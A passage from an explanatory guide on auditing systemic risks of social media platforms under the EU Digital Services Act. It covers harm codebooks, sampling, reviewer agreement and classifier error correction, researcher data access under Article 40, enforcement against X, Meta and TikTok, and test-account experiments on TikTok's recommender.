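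The team developed the tree in three workshops, the largest with 20 participants, and has not yet evaluated it in a real audit. They also concede that dividing a platform into parts may hide risks that arise when the parts act together. This is a problem for their other test case, compulsive use of TikTok by minors, where the concern is the combined effect of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommender.

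### Deciding what counts as harmful

People who label videos need to know which definition of harmful content to apply. A video that urges fourteen-year-olds to skip meals may be lawful and may break the platform's terms of service, and it is the kind of content parents worry about. The DSA relies on other EU laws and the laws of member states to define "illegal" content, so whether a video is illegal can also depend on the country.

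Some platforms count violations of their own rules. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 reports from the first round under the DSA. YouTube estimates a "Violative Video Rate", the share of rule-breaking videos that its systems have failed to detect. Snapchat's equivalent also includes illegal content. These rates depend on the platform's rules as well as its content. If a company dropped its ban on extreme dieting content, its rate would fall even though the feed had not improved.

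The 2025 paper recommends writing a *codebook* that defines each category before labelling starts. For illegal content, the codebook should cite the relevant laws. For harms that no law defines, the investigator has to write the categories. In the fasting case, a video might count as harmful if it encourages viewers to fast or skip meals to lose weight, or presents extreme thinness as a goal. Religious fasting, news reports and accounts of recovery would not count. Teenagers should see the draft, because they know the slang that creators use to get around moderation. Under a recital of the DSA, companies should likewise test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

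The outcome is the share of the first 200 videos in the main feed each day, over seven days, that the reviewers label as encouraging extreme food restriction. The question is whether this share is higher for test accounts that watch dieting videos to the end than for matching accounts that skip them. If the two groups differ by no more than identical accounts differ from each other, the study has found no support for the scenario.

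### Drawing a sample

In a study that uses test accounts, the sample is whatever the feed shows them. An investigator with access to a platform's records has to choose which videos to examine, and that choice affects what the result means.

- *Before or after moderation.* A sample from before moderation shows what people upload. A sample from afterwards shows what is left for users to see, and it says more about how well the moderation works.
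- *Videos or views.* In a simple random sample, every video has the same chance of selection. If 40 of 1,000 videos are harmful, the result will be about 4%. But if those 40 attract a tenth of all views, the share of viewing is 10%. To estimate exposure, the investigator can give each video a chance of selection in proportion to its views.
- *One sample or several.* In *stratified sampling*, the investigator divides the material into groups, for example by language, and samples each one separately. This keeps Maltese from disappearing among the German and French videos. With too many groups, each becomes too small to interpret.

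Searching by hashtag is easier but finds only posts that people have labelled in the expected way. Collecting posts late also leaves gaps. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month during the first year and a half, so a study that starts a year late would miss more than a fifth. Platforms remove rule-breaking posts on purpose, so the remaining posts will probably look less harmful than the full set.

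The companies' own sampling is hard to judge. YouTube mentions "statistically significant samples" without giving their size or saying whether they include comments and short videos. Meta refers only to "continuous testing". Sekwenz and colleagues consider Snapchat the best example, with daily random samples and a stated 5% margin of error. If this means five percentage points, a measured rate of 4% could be anything from zero to 9%, which is too wide a range for a rare harm.

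### Labelling by people and by classifiers

Reviewers need to see enough context. The comment "Yes, let's do that" is harmless unless it answers an antisemitic proposal, and a post that quotes a slur to condemn it may look like a violation on its own.

Even with context, reviewers disagree. Sekwenz and colleagues want at least two people to label every item independently and a panel of experts to settle the differences. The team should also report how often the reviewers agreed, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. This correction matters most when harm is rare. Two people who each label a random 4% of videos as harmful will agree on about 92% of them, because both call nearly everything harmless. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers agree on 98% of the videos, kappa is (0.98 −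 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about 0.75, while 92% agreement gives a kappa of zero.

People can't watch millions of videos, so large studies often use a *classifier*, a program that labels content automatically. Suppose 4% of 10,000 videos are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 320 | 80 | 400 |
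| Harmless | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 8% of the videos, twice the true share of harmful ones, and most of the videos it flags are harmless. This happens because its 5% error rate applies to the 9,600 harmless videos, while its good catch rate applies to only the 400 harmful ones.

If the investigator knows both error rates, simple arithmetic recovers the truth:

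true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected share is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, or 4%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. If the rate is really 6%, the true share is 2.7%, and if it is 4%, the true share is 5.3%.

Having people check part of the classifier's work is safer. They might label 400 of the flagged videos and 1,000 of the others. If 160 of the flagged ones are harmful (40%) and nine of the others are (0.9%), the estimate for the whole set is 320 plus about 83 harmful videos, or 4%. Checking only the flagged videos would leave out the harmful ones that the classifier missed.

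Labelling errors also distort comparisons. Suppose 8% of the videos shown to accounts that watch dieting videos are harmful, compared with 4% for other accounts. The same classifier would put these shares at 11% and 8%, so a doubling would look like an increase of little more than a third. Errors that differ between groups are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless videos in Arabic but 5% in German, and the true share of harmful videos is 4% in both, the measured shares will be about 13% for Arabic and 8% for German. An investigator comparing languages therefore has to check the classifier's error rates in each language.

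### The dispute over an undefined risk

Investigators have to make all these choices themselves because the DSA doesn't define "systemic risk". Regulators could naturally use the Board's yearly report to give some direction. The first report came out on 18 November 2025 and followed the four groups of risks in Article 34 in order.

In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, Scott (2025) describes the EU report as a recap of what companies and outside groups had already said publicly. Companies reported grooming and material that sexualises children, marketplaces reported unregulated medical products, and X reported that abuse drove users to censor themselves. Companies and civil society groups worried that recommenders might promote harmful content to increase engagement. Scott also considers the report political. The American government had likened the DSA to censorship,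 and the Board repeatedly stressed that platforms themselves threaten free speech when they remove too much.

*Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk*, by EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers that had contributed to the Board's report, calls the report "basically a summary" of the companies' self-assessments and outside input. The report's status was also easy to misread. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE, announced a set of "effective measures" against the risks, although the Board had declined to call the measures good practice.

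The fullest critique comes from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) objects that readers cannot trace the Board's claims to particular sources, and that the Board never examines which risks are most frequent or how they differ between countries, although the DSA calls for this. Watolla also mistakenly accuses the Board of covering only harms that have already happened. The accusation rests on the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which means the opposite. The Board repeats this statement in its second report, next to a reminder that a risk of harm differs from actual harm.

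Watolla compared the companies' own risk ratings and found no common scale. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest rates its risk from illegal content as "medium" before countermeasures and "low" after them. Facebook puts child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before and tier 2 after. Because the scales differ, people outside the companies can't tell from these ratings which of the two services is safer.

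Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* finds little improvement in how platforms assess risks to elections and civic discourse. It describes the second round of assessments, a year later, as "consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". Its recommendations include measurable indicators from the platforms and clearer expectations about method from the Commission.

The case for leaving the category open is that a fixed list of harms would soon be out of date. The Board comes close to making this argument in its second report, of July 2026, where it says that the framework allows the "flexible identification" of features that may harm minors and helps enforcement keep pace with technology. This defends the result but doesn't prove that legislators planned it. Still, the openness has had some use. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta breached the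 DSA through the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, even though Article 34 doesn't mention addictive design. The Board's report offers little help with method, since it still names no best practices and warns readers not to treat it as guidance on compliance.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because flexibility is useful for the list of harms, whereas most of the complaints are about how companies measure and report them. The Commission could leave the list open but expect every company to publish its definition of each harm, its sample sizes and the share of users exposed. Readers could then compare Pinterest with Facebook, and a company or a regulator could still add a new harm the following year.

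## Getting the data

Until companies publish such figures, outsiders have to find other ways to learn what users see. This has become harder. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. The DSA has since created new sources, but they are patchy, so researchers still rely on methods that predate the Act.

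### Six methods that need no inside access

Panigutti and colleagues list six such methods. One uses "carrier puppets", test accounts that also publish posts or buy advertisements and so carry effects to real users.

| Method | What it sees | What it misses | Typical error | Legal or ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Large numbers of posts and accounts, in a tidy format | Usually, what individual users saw | Missing records that look like missing posts | The company sets the terms and can end access |
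| Scraping | Whatever a public page displays | Personal feeds, private and deleted posts | A new page layout breaks the program | Terms of service often forbid it |
| Crowdsourcing and data donation | What real people saw | People who don't volunteer | Volunteers differ from other users | Needs consent and strong privacy protection |
| Surveys and interviews | Experiences, feelings and habits | What the algorithm did | Faulty memory, or answers that people think sound acceptable | Questions may distress vulnerable people |
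| Test accounts | How a feed reacts to controlled behaviour | Real users and the harm they suffer | The accounts behave unlike people | Terms of service often forbid automated accounts |
| Carrier puppets | How a platform treats a post or an advertisement | Why the platform treats it that way | Real users' reactions get mixed up with the algorithm's choices | Real people see the material without having agreed to a study |

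An API lets one program request data from another in a fixed format. A researcher might request every public post from March with a certain hashtag and receive thousands of labelled records within minutes. But the company decides what the records contain, so they may include a fasting video's total views but not how many of the viewers were fourteen.

A scraper doesn't need the company's help, but someone has to keep checking it, because a small change to the page can make it record the wrong number or nothing at all. A scraper that isn't logged in also can't see a personal feed, so it could collect fasting videos from public profiles but not find out whose feeds they reached.

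Volunteers can fill that gap. They can install a browser extension that records what appears on their screens, or use their right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to request their own data from the platform and pass it on. The data come from real feeds, but the volunteers may not be typical. Suppose harmful videos make up 10% of the feed for girls who watch dieting videos and 1% for other girls. If half the volunteers but only a tenth of all girls watch dieting videos, the average in the donated data will be 5.5%, while the true average is 1.9%. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the groups according to their true sizes, if they know them.

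Surveys can reveal what no log contains, such as whether a girl felt worse after an evening on the app. They are much weaker evidence of what the recommender did, since she may not remember whether a video came from the feed or from a friend.

With test accounts, researchers don't have to rely on users' memories, because they decide what the accounts do. Simple programs can easily run many accounts, but they behave crudely. People can run accounts more flexibly, but this takes a lot of time, and they still have to guess how a fourteen-year-old would behave.

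Carrier puppets need the most care. To find out whether a platform removes videos that encourage fasting, a researcher could upload some, but real girls might watch them before moderators reviewed them. Harmless posts are a better choice when they are enough to answer the research question, as in the charity's comparison of lawful posts in Arabic and German.

Most of the studies that Panigutti and colleagues reviewed combine several methods. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, argue that no single method can establish how severe and how likely a systemic risk is. Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA*, recommend combining observation with experiments, partly because one method can make up for access that researchers lack in another. Researchers can also share preparatory work. At one of the project's workshops,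 teams studying TikTok merged their lists of political accounts into a single public dataset.

### Sources that the DSA has opened

The easiest place to start is the companies' own reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of risk assessments and audit reports that users can search with an AI assistant, which gives page references. The search matches exact words, so a query for "fasting" would miss a passage about "extreme dieting", and errors in the extracted text can hide tables and footnotes. A search without results is therefore weak evidence that a company has ignored a risk.

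*Advertisement repositories.* Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements they show, with each entry kept until a year after the advertisement was last shown. An entry gives the advertisement's content, the advertiser, whoever paid for it, the dates it ran, the main criteria for including or excluding groups of users, and the number of people reached. In the fasting case, a researcher could look up slimming teas and see whether the sellers had targeted young women. The archive might not reveal whether the platform itself had steered an advertisement towards women, because the Act doesn't require a breakdown of viewers by sex when the advertiser targeted everyone.

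Some companies have fought this duty in court. As Peers recounts, Amazon won an interim ruling that delayed publication of information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it after the Commission appealed. The EU courts also refused to suspend the duty for Pornhub and XVideos. The structure of the archives is a problem too. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026) welcomed the Commission's plan to draft guidelines that would streamline this structure, make the archives more transparent for regulators and help independent outsiders review them. Until the guidelines are in place, anyone comparing platforms should check whether a term such as "reach" has the same meaning in each archive.

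Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send the Commission a statement of reasons for each decision to remove or restrict content. The statements appear in the public Transparency Database almost in real time, so a researcher can count removals by platform, type of content and stated ground, and see whether the platform says it used automation.

The database does not contain the posts themselves or anything that moderators left up, so the charity could count removals but couldn't judge whether the deleted Arabic posts were lawful. If removals of self-harm content fall by half, users may be posting less of it, moderators may be missing more, or the company may have started filing it under another category. The platforms also write the statements, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

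Researchers who want public data, meaning data that anyone can already see on a platform, apply directly to the company under Article 40(12). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider this route before requesting confidential data. The regulator can't make the request for them, so the company initially decides whether to let someone study it. What counts as public is also disputed, so Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues want a broad definition that applies to every platform.

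Researchers can report the outcome of their data access requests in Klinger, Ohme and Seiling's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*. These reports suggest that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Because reporting is voluntary, these figures may not reflect the true rates. Approval also doesn't guarantee good data. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy" and complain about the high fees for X's API.

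### Applying for non-public data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules on vetted researchers' access to data under Article 40(4). It took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Communications Regulation Commission's *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*. An application for access goes through up to seven steps.

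1. *Find out what data exist.* Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also ask for data that a catalogue leaves out. The regulation's examples include what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and records of changes to moderation systems. On paper, therefore, researchers could now carry out AlgorithmWatch's proposal to trace changes in moderation code.

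2. *Apply to a Digital Services Coordinator.* Researchers use an online portal and can choose the coordinator in their own country or the one where the platform has its EU base. The first only gives an opinion, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains, and the second decides. For most large platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán, which accepts documents only in English or Irish.

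3. *Make the case.* Applicants must document their affiliation, their funding and their independence of commercial interests. They must also explain why they need these particular data for this particular period, and how they will protect them. For personal data, they need a legal basis under the GDPR and an assessment of the privacy risks. If they could get the data elsewhere, they have to justify the request, for example with evidence that the other source is unreliable.

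4. *Wait for a decision.* The coordinator has 80 working days, or longer in justified cases. It then either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the applicants why it won't. The reasoned request sets the dates and conditions of access. The platform may have to transfer the data, or to let researchers analyse them in a secure environment from which they can't take copies. The coordinator publishes a summary of the request.

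5. *Answer the platform's objections.* The platform has to substantiate any objection. If it says that it lacks the data, the coordinator considers whether this is permanent. If it claims a risk to security or confidential information, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the access conditions already prevent it. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. This stage takes up to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*.

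6. *Go through mediation, if the platform asks for it.* The platform has five working days to propose mediation and pays for it. The coordinator can decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to begin and at most another 40 to finish. If they can't agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

7. *Receive the data.* The platform must supply any codebooks and records of changes that researchers need to understand the data. It can't restrict standard analytical tools or demand early deletion unless the reasoned request says so.

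If every stage uses its full time limit, a researcher waits about 33 weeks for the data, not counting holidays, extensions or lawsuits. Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* points out that a platform that disputes the researcher's right to any data at all may have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law soon after it receives the reasoned request. For the parents in the fasting case, a 33-week wait is too long to help their daughters, but it could suit a university that wants to study the same feeds over several years.

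### The first year of applications

A team including Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. It wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had amplified candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that the API had failed to deliver, and for non-public material such as reported content and TikTok's internal rules for moderators.

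The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team hadn't sufficiently shown its researchers' status, its independence, its data security, its need for the data and the chosen period, or how it would publish results without exposing personal data. The three members worked full-time at two Dutch universities, but their proof was in a language the regulator doesn't accept. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply because they had submitted the application in the Netherlands. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

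They don't blame the regulator for being strict, since the data could expose both private lives and weaknesses in elections. Some of the platforms that make a similar argument about sensitivity regularly sell such data, as Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, pointed out in a September 2026 lecture summarised in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Her point weakens the platforms' case, but it doesn't remove the risk to users, who never agreed to have their data sold or studied. Strict security rules are reasonable, but turning down university staff over the language of an employment document protects nobody. The coordinators could avoid this by checking such formalities in the first week.

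By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, on topics including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. On 16 September, Bruns reported that the coordinators had not approved any applications, so no project had started with data from this route almost eleven months after the portal opened.

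The 80-day limit had passed for all 49 applications by roughly the second week of September, so the coordinators had presumably refused many or extended the deadline. Weller said they go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. In Ireland, the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission, entitles the regulator to demand more information at any time before it decides. Some delay is normal in a new procedure, and several coordinators published guidance only after the first applications had arrived. Still, anyone planning a study should have a version that does not need non-public data.

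A study that compares platforms needs a separate application for each one. Weller also described the data catalogues as superficial so far, so applicants have to guess what a company stores and may request data that doesn't exist.

### Enforcement over public data

The Commission has acted mainly on access to public data, where it can intervene without waiting for a coordinator to approve a researcher. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers follow burdensome procedures to get public data, which often left them with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond before the Commission makes any decision.

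In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first final decision under the DSA. The decision covered X's misleading "verified" badges, its advertisement repository and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission objected, for example, that X's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping. This objection also matters for other platforms, which have often relied on their terms of service to deter scrapers. Researchers who scrape must still meet the conditions in Article 40(12) and comply with data protection law.

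AliExpress avoided a decision on access by making commitments that the Commission accepted. When the Commission reviewed its enforcement on access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was the one on X.

Researchers may also go to court, but Peers notes that the EU courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA themselves. In February 2025, Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group, obtained an urgent order from a Berlin court requiring X to provide public data on the German election. The court lifted the order that May for lack of urgency. An election study can lose much of its value during such a dispute, even if the researcher eventually wins.

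### Checking a source before relying on it

A small test can show a researcher how far an API's results are off, which complaints that it is "buggy" don't. Suppose the team in the fasting case collects links to 500 public dieting videos from the site and requests the same videos through the API on the same day. If the API returns 440, 12% are missing.

The team then has to find out whether the missing videos differ from the others. If 25 of the 500 videos encourage extreme food restriction, the true share is 5%. If 15 of those 25 are among the 60 missing ones, the API contains only ten harmful videos out of 440, or 2.3%, which is less than half the true share. The team should also compare view counts and dates for the videos in the API, because a complete list can still contain wrong figures.

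The results of this test can also support a request for data under Article 40(4). Under the delegated regulation, applicants can cite the poor quality of data from other sources as a reason for the request, and a measured gap in quality makes a stronger application than a general complaint.

Self-reported moderation data are harder to check because outsiders don't have a full list of what the platform did. Researchers can partly test the data by asking users for the removal notices they received and looking for entries in the Transparency Database that match by date, type of content and stated reason. They can also compare the database totals with the company's own reports for the same period. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as different ways of counting repeat decisions, but researchers need to know the cause before using either figure.

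TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir say it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic content on the platform. Without an estimate of how much TikTok missed, researchers can't tell from this figure how well its detection works.

### What auditors and platforms can use

A platform's logs can record which videos it showed to which accounts, so it doesn't need to reconstruct feeds from donated screenshots. In the fasting case, it could count how many fourteen-year-old girls saw more than ten harmful videos last week and how many of those videos came from the recommender. Outsiders could only estimate these numbers from volunteers' data. But the logs contain only what the company chose to record, and the ages in them are wrong for children who lied about their age when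 they signed up.

A compliance auditor's access includes the platform's test environments. These are separate copies of a system in which the auditor can change an input and rerun the recommender without affecting users. The auditor could also test moderation with harmful videos that nobody outside would see. But no real teenagers react in a test environment, so it can't reproduce how a feed and its users influence each other over several weeks.

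A platform can run an A/B experiment, in which it gives two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment should average out differences between the users. It would be wrong to show some girls more fasting videos to see what happens. But the platform could stop counting long views of dieting videos as a sign of interest for half the girls, then check whether they see fewer harmful videos than the others.

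Vetted researchers can request the results of past A/B tests, but the delegated regulation doesn't let them make a company run a new one. The old results may not cover the harm they are studying, since a company testing whether a feature increased viewing time may never have measured sleep or distress. A compliance auditor who receives such results should ask for the full list of experiments on the feature, so that the company can't hand over only the reassuring results.

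Auditors can also check inside and outside data against each other. An auditor could run 20 test accounts from ordinary phones, record every video they receive and compare the recordings with the company's logs. If some of the videos are missing from the logs, the auditor should find out why before trusting the logs for millions of other users.

The least access that an investigator needs depends on both the study design and the claim.

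| Study design and claim | Least access needed | When more is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering: this harm occurs | An ordinary account and dated screenshots | To learn whether others are affected, add interviews or donated data |
| Reverse-engineering: this input changes the results | Test accounts, or an advertiser's account for advertising systems | To test moderation with harmful material, use the platform's test environment |
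| Interface design: this feature may steer users | An ordinary account | To assess a feature before launch, get the company's prototype |
| Risk-measuring: the feed shows more harmful content after certain behaviour | Test accounts and people to label the content | To separate the steps inside the recommender, get system access |
| Risk-measuring: real users see this much harmful content | Donated data from a varied group of volunteers | For a reliable figure for all users, get exposure records under Article 40(4) or from inside the company |
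| Risk-measuring: a change to the algorithm reduces harm to real users | Results of a suitable A/B experiment, together with a measure of users' wellbeing | If no suitable experiment exists, the platform has to run one |

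## Finding out how the interface and the algorithm work

Interface design studies and reverse-engineering studies are the two designs that explain how a harm might come about. An ordinary account and a few test accounts are enough to run them.

### Reading an interface

Interface specialists look for *affordances*, the actions that a design makes possible or easy. Autoplay makes it easy to keep watching, because viewers have to act only if they want to stop. The idea helps specialists compare features that look different, such as buttons in two apps that both let users express anger with one tap.

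Panigutti and colleagues divide an interface design study into three steps.

1. *Scope.* Choose the service and the part of it to examine, such as TikTok's "For You" feed.
2. *Affordances.* Go through the screen, or screenshots of it, and list what each element lets users do or encourages them to do.
3. *Outcomes.* Judge whether those actions could lead to harm. Specialists can rely on their own assessment, interview users and designers, or watch people use the interface in a laboratory.

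Their main example is Munn's study of the comment section on YouTube, which identified five elements that encourage provocative comments:

- users can vote comments up or down;
- a downvote doesn't reduce the number of upvotes;
- the comments with the most engagement appear at the top;
- people can comment anonymously;
- no reputation system rewards people who write good comments.

Suppose someone posts an insult under a political video. Supporters vote it up, while opponents vote it down and write angry replies, neither of which lowers its ranking. The engagement moves it to the top, where more people see it and react, and other users learn what gets attention. Munn concluded that this loop fosters toxic and polarising discussion.

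The argument is plausible, and a designer could act on it immediately by changing how downvotes count. But it doesn't establish that YouTube's comments are angrier than they would be under another layout, since people who argue about politics may be rude anywhere. It also applies only to the layout Munn examined.

Another team surveyed users about YouTube's "Up next" recommendations. The feature lets people stumble on videos they may like, which also gives the platform more data about them. The team found that the feature weakened users' sense of being in control. The same affordance brings a benefit and a possible harm, and a specialist who looked only for harm might have missed the benefit. Asking users also supports the third step better than an expert's opinion alone, at least for something like a sense of control, which only users can report.

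### The case against TikTok's addictive design

The European Commission used similar reasoning on 6 February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA through addictive design. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among the features at issue. Together, these features make it easy to keep using the app without deciding to. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos "rewards" users, fuels the urge to scroll and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use and weaken self-control.

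The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. An outside specialist could have read the research and the published versions of the risk assessments, and interviewed experts, but would not have had the internal data and documents.

The Commission's case against TikTok has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that TikTok assessed the risk badly. To show this, the Commission can point to what the assessment left out, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could presumably have taken both figures from its own logs. The Commission doesn't have to count compulsive users, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects.

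The second part is that TikTok's countermeasures don't work, and the published reasoning for this is thinner. The Commission says that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. Both observations about the design are sound, but whether the tools reduce use has to be tested. TikTok could do this with an A/B experiment on a break screen that is harder to dismiss.

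TikTok's own 2025 risk assessment doesn't show what autoplay or any other feature contributes to the risk either. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company gave one set of ratings to a broad category that includes extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos and social comparison. TikTok rated the risk "medium-high" before countermeasures and "medium" after them. Isola adds that TikTok judges its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

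The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The proceedings opened on 19 February 2024, and the Commission had not issued a final decision by 6 November 2026 (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). It made a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July.

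That same day in November, the Commission added a separate preliminary finding against TikTok, about "rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed. Officials said this one concerned the recommender, not notifications or endless scrolling (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok disputes this finding too. It still has to respond formally (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

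The Commission argued in November, among other points, that viewing time and interactions influence the feed more than a user's tap on "not interested". To check this, an investigator has to press the button and observe how the feed responds, rather than just look at the button.

### Five steps of reverse engineering

Panigutti and colleagues set out five steps, which the "not interested" button can illustrate.

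1. *Scope.* Choose the service and the function, here the main video feed and the button.
2. *Hypothesis.* State what should happen. If the button works, tapping it on dieting videos will reduce the share of dieting videos over the next three days.
3. *Experimental design.* The treatment is the tap, and the outcome is the share of dieting videos among the next 200. Location, device and time of day must be the same for all accounts. So must viewing time, because an account that taps and swipes away at once has also watched for less time. Pairs of accounts that never tap supply the noise baseline.
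4. *Data collection.* Record every video that each account receives, in order, with the time.
5. *Analysis.* Compare the groups and test whether chance could explain the gap.

If the accounts that tap the button receive fewer dieting videos for a day and then as many as before, its effect is short-lived. The Commission similarly claims that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while.

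In a *black-box* study, the investigator knows only what goes in and what comes out. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) is a well-known early example. Boeker and Urman ran automated accounts in matched pairs and changed one thing at a time, such as the location, the language, how long an account watched a video, or whether it liked a video or followed its creator. Following had the strongest influence on what TikTok recommended next. Lingering on a video influenced the feed about as strongly as liking it, so a user could end up with a narrow feed without pressing anything.

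In a *grey-box* study, investigators know something about the system's internal stages and design experiments to test one of them. Andreou and colleagues did this in 2018 with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" feature, which explains to users why they received an advertisement. They divided the process into three stages: Facebook infers facts about its users, the advertiser selects an audience, and Facebook matches users with advertisements. They suspected that the explanations left out some of the advertiser's criteria. To check, they bought advertisements themselves, so they knew the true criteria, and collected the explanations with a browser extension. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

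This approach let the researchers check Facebook against choices they had made themselves. With an ordinary advertisement, they would have had to guess what the advertiser had chosen. The weakness is that if researchers misunderstand the stages, the whole experiment can test a part that doesn't exist.

### Subtracting the noise

A team that ignores the noise baseline will overstate every effect it finds.

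Suppose each account receives 200 videos. Two identical accounts differ in 80 of them, or 40%. An account that follows several creators differs in 110 videos, or 55%, from its control, which follows nobody. Since 80 videos would have differed anyway, following creators explains 30 of the differences, or 15 percentage points. It reduces the number of shared videos by a quarter, from 120 to 90.

One pair of each kind isn't enough to trust the 15 points. The team might run five pairs of each:

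| | Videos that differ within each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical accounts | 34%, 38%, 40%, 42%, 46% | 40% |
| One account follows creators | 49%, 53%, 55%, 57%, 61% | 55% |

Every treated pair differs more than every identical pair. If following had no effect, the treated pairs would produce the five highest of the ten results only once in 252 times. If the identical pairs had ranged from 20% to 60%, the same average gap of 15 points would have been much weaker evidence.

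Subtraction works badly when the noise is very high. If identical accounts differ in 90% of their videos, a treatment can add at most ten percentage points, even if it changes the feed completely. Two football fans may both see only football and still have hardly any videos in common. When the noise is this high, the team should compare topics or creators instead of individual videos, and should decide this before seeing the results. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated the early TikTok studies in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion.

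### Repeating a study three years later

Mosnar and colleagues, from the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, ran their accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman. In each scenario, a control and a treated account browsed TikTok's website at the same time. They completed four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart to give the recommender time to adjust. In one scenario, the two accounts behaved identically to provide a noise baseline. In the others, the treated account appeared to be in Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine instead of the United States, or it watched, liked or followed differently. The team repeated some scenarios with new accounts and found no significant differences.

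This time watching was the strongest signal, and its influence grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. The team also used data protection law to request the accounts' own records from TikTok, and these suggested that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some scenarios. The "follow" button didn't seem to work on the website even for ordinary accounts. The weak effect of following may therefore come from a faulty button rather than a change to TikTok's algorithm, and it provides little evidence about the phone app.

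Data from real users also link watching to personalisation. Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) found in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* that the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds watched 93% of a video on average, compared with 84% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. This difference alone doesn't show that watching drives the feed, because people may watch more of a video when TikTok has matched it well to their taste. Experiments with test accounts can establish the direction of cause and effect, while data from real users show that the pattern isn't just a product of artificial behaviour.

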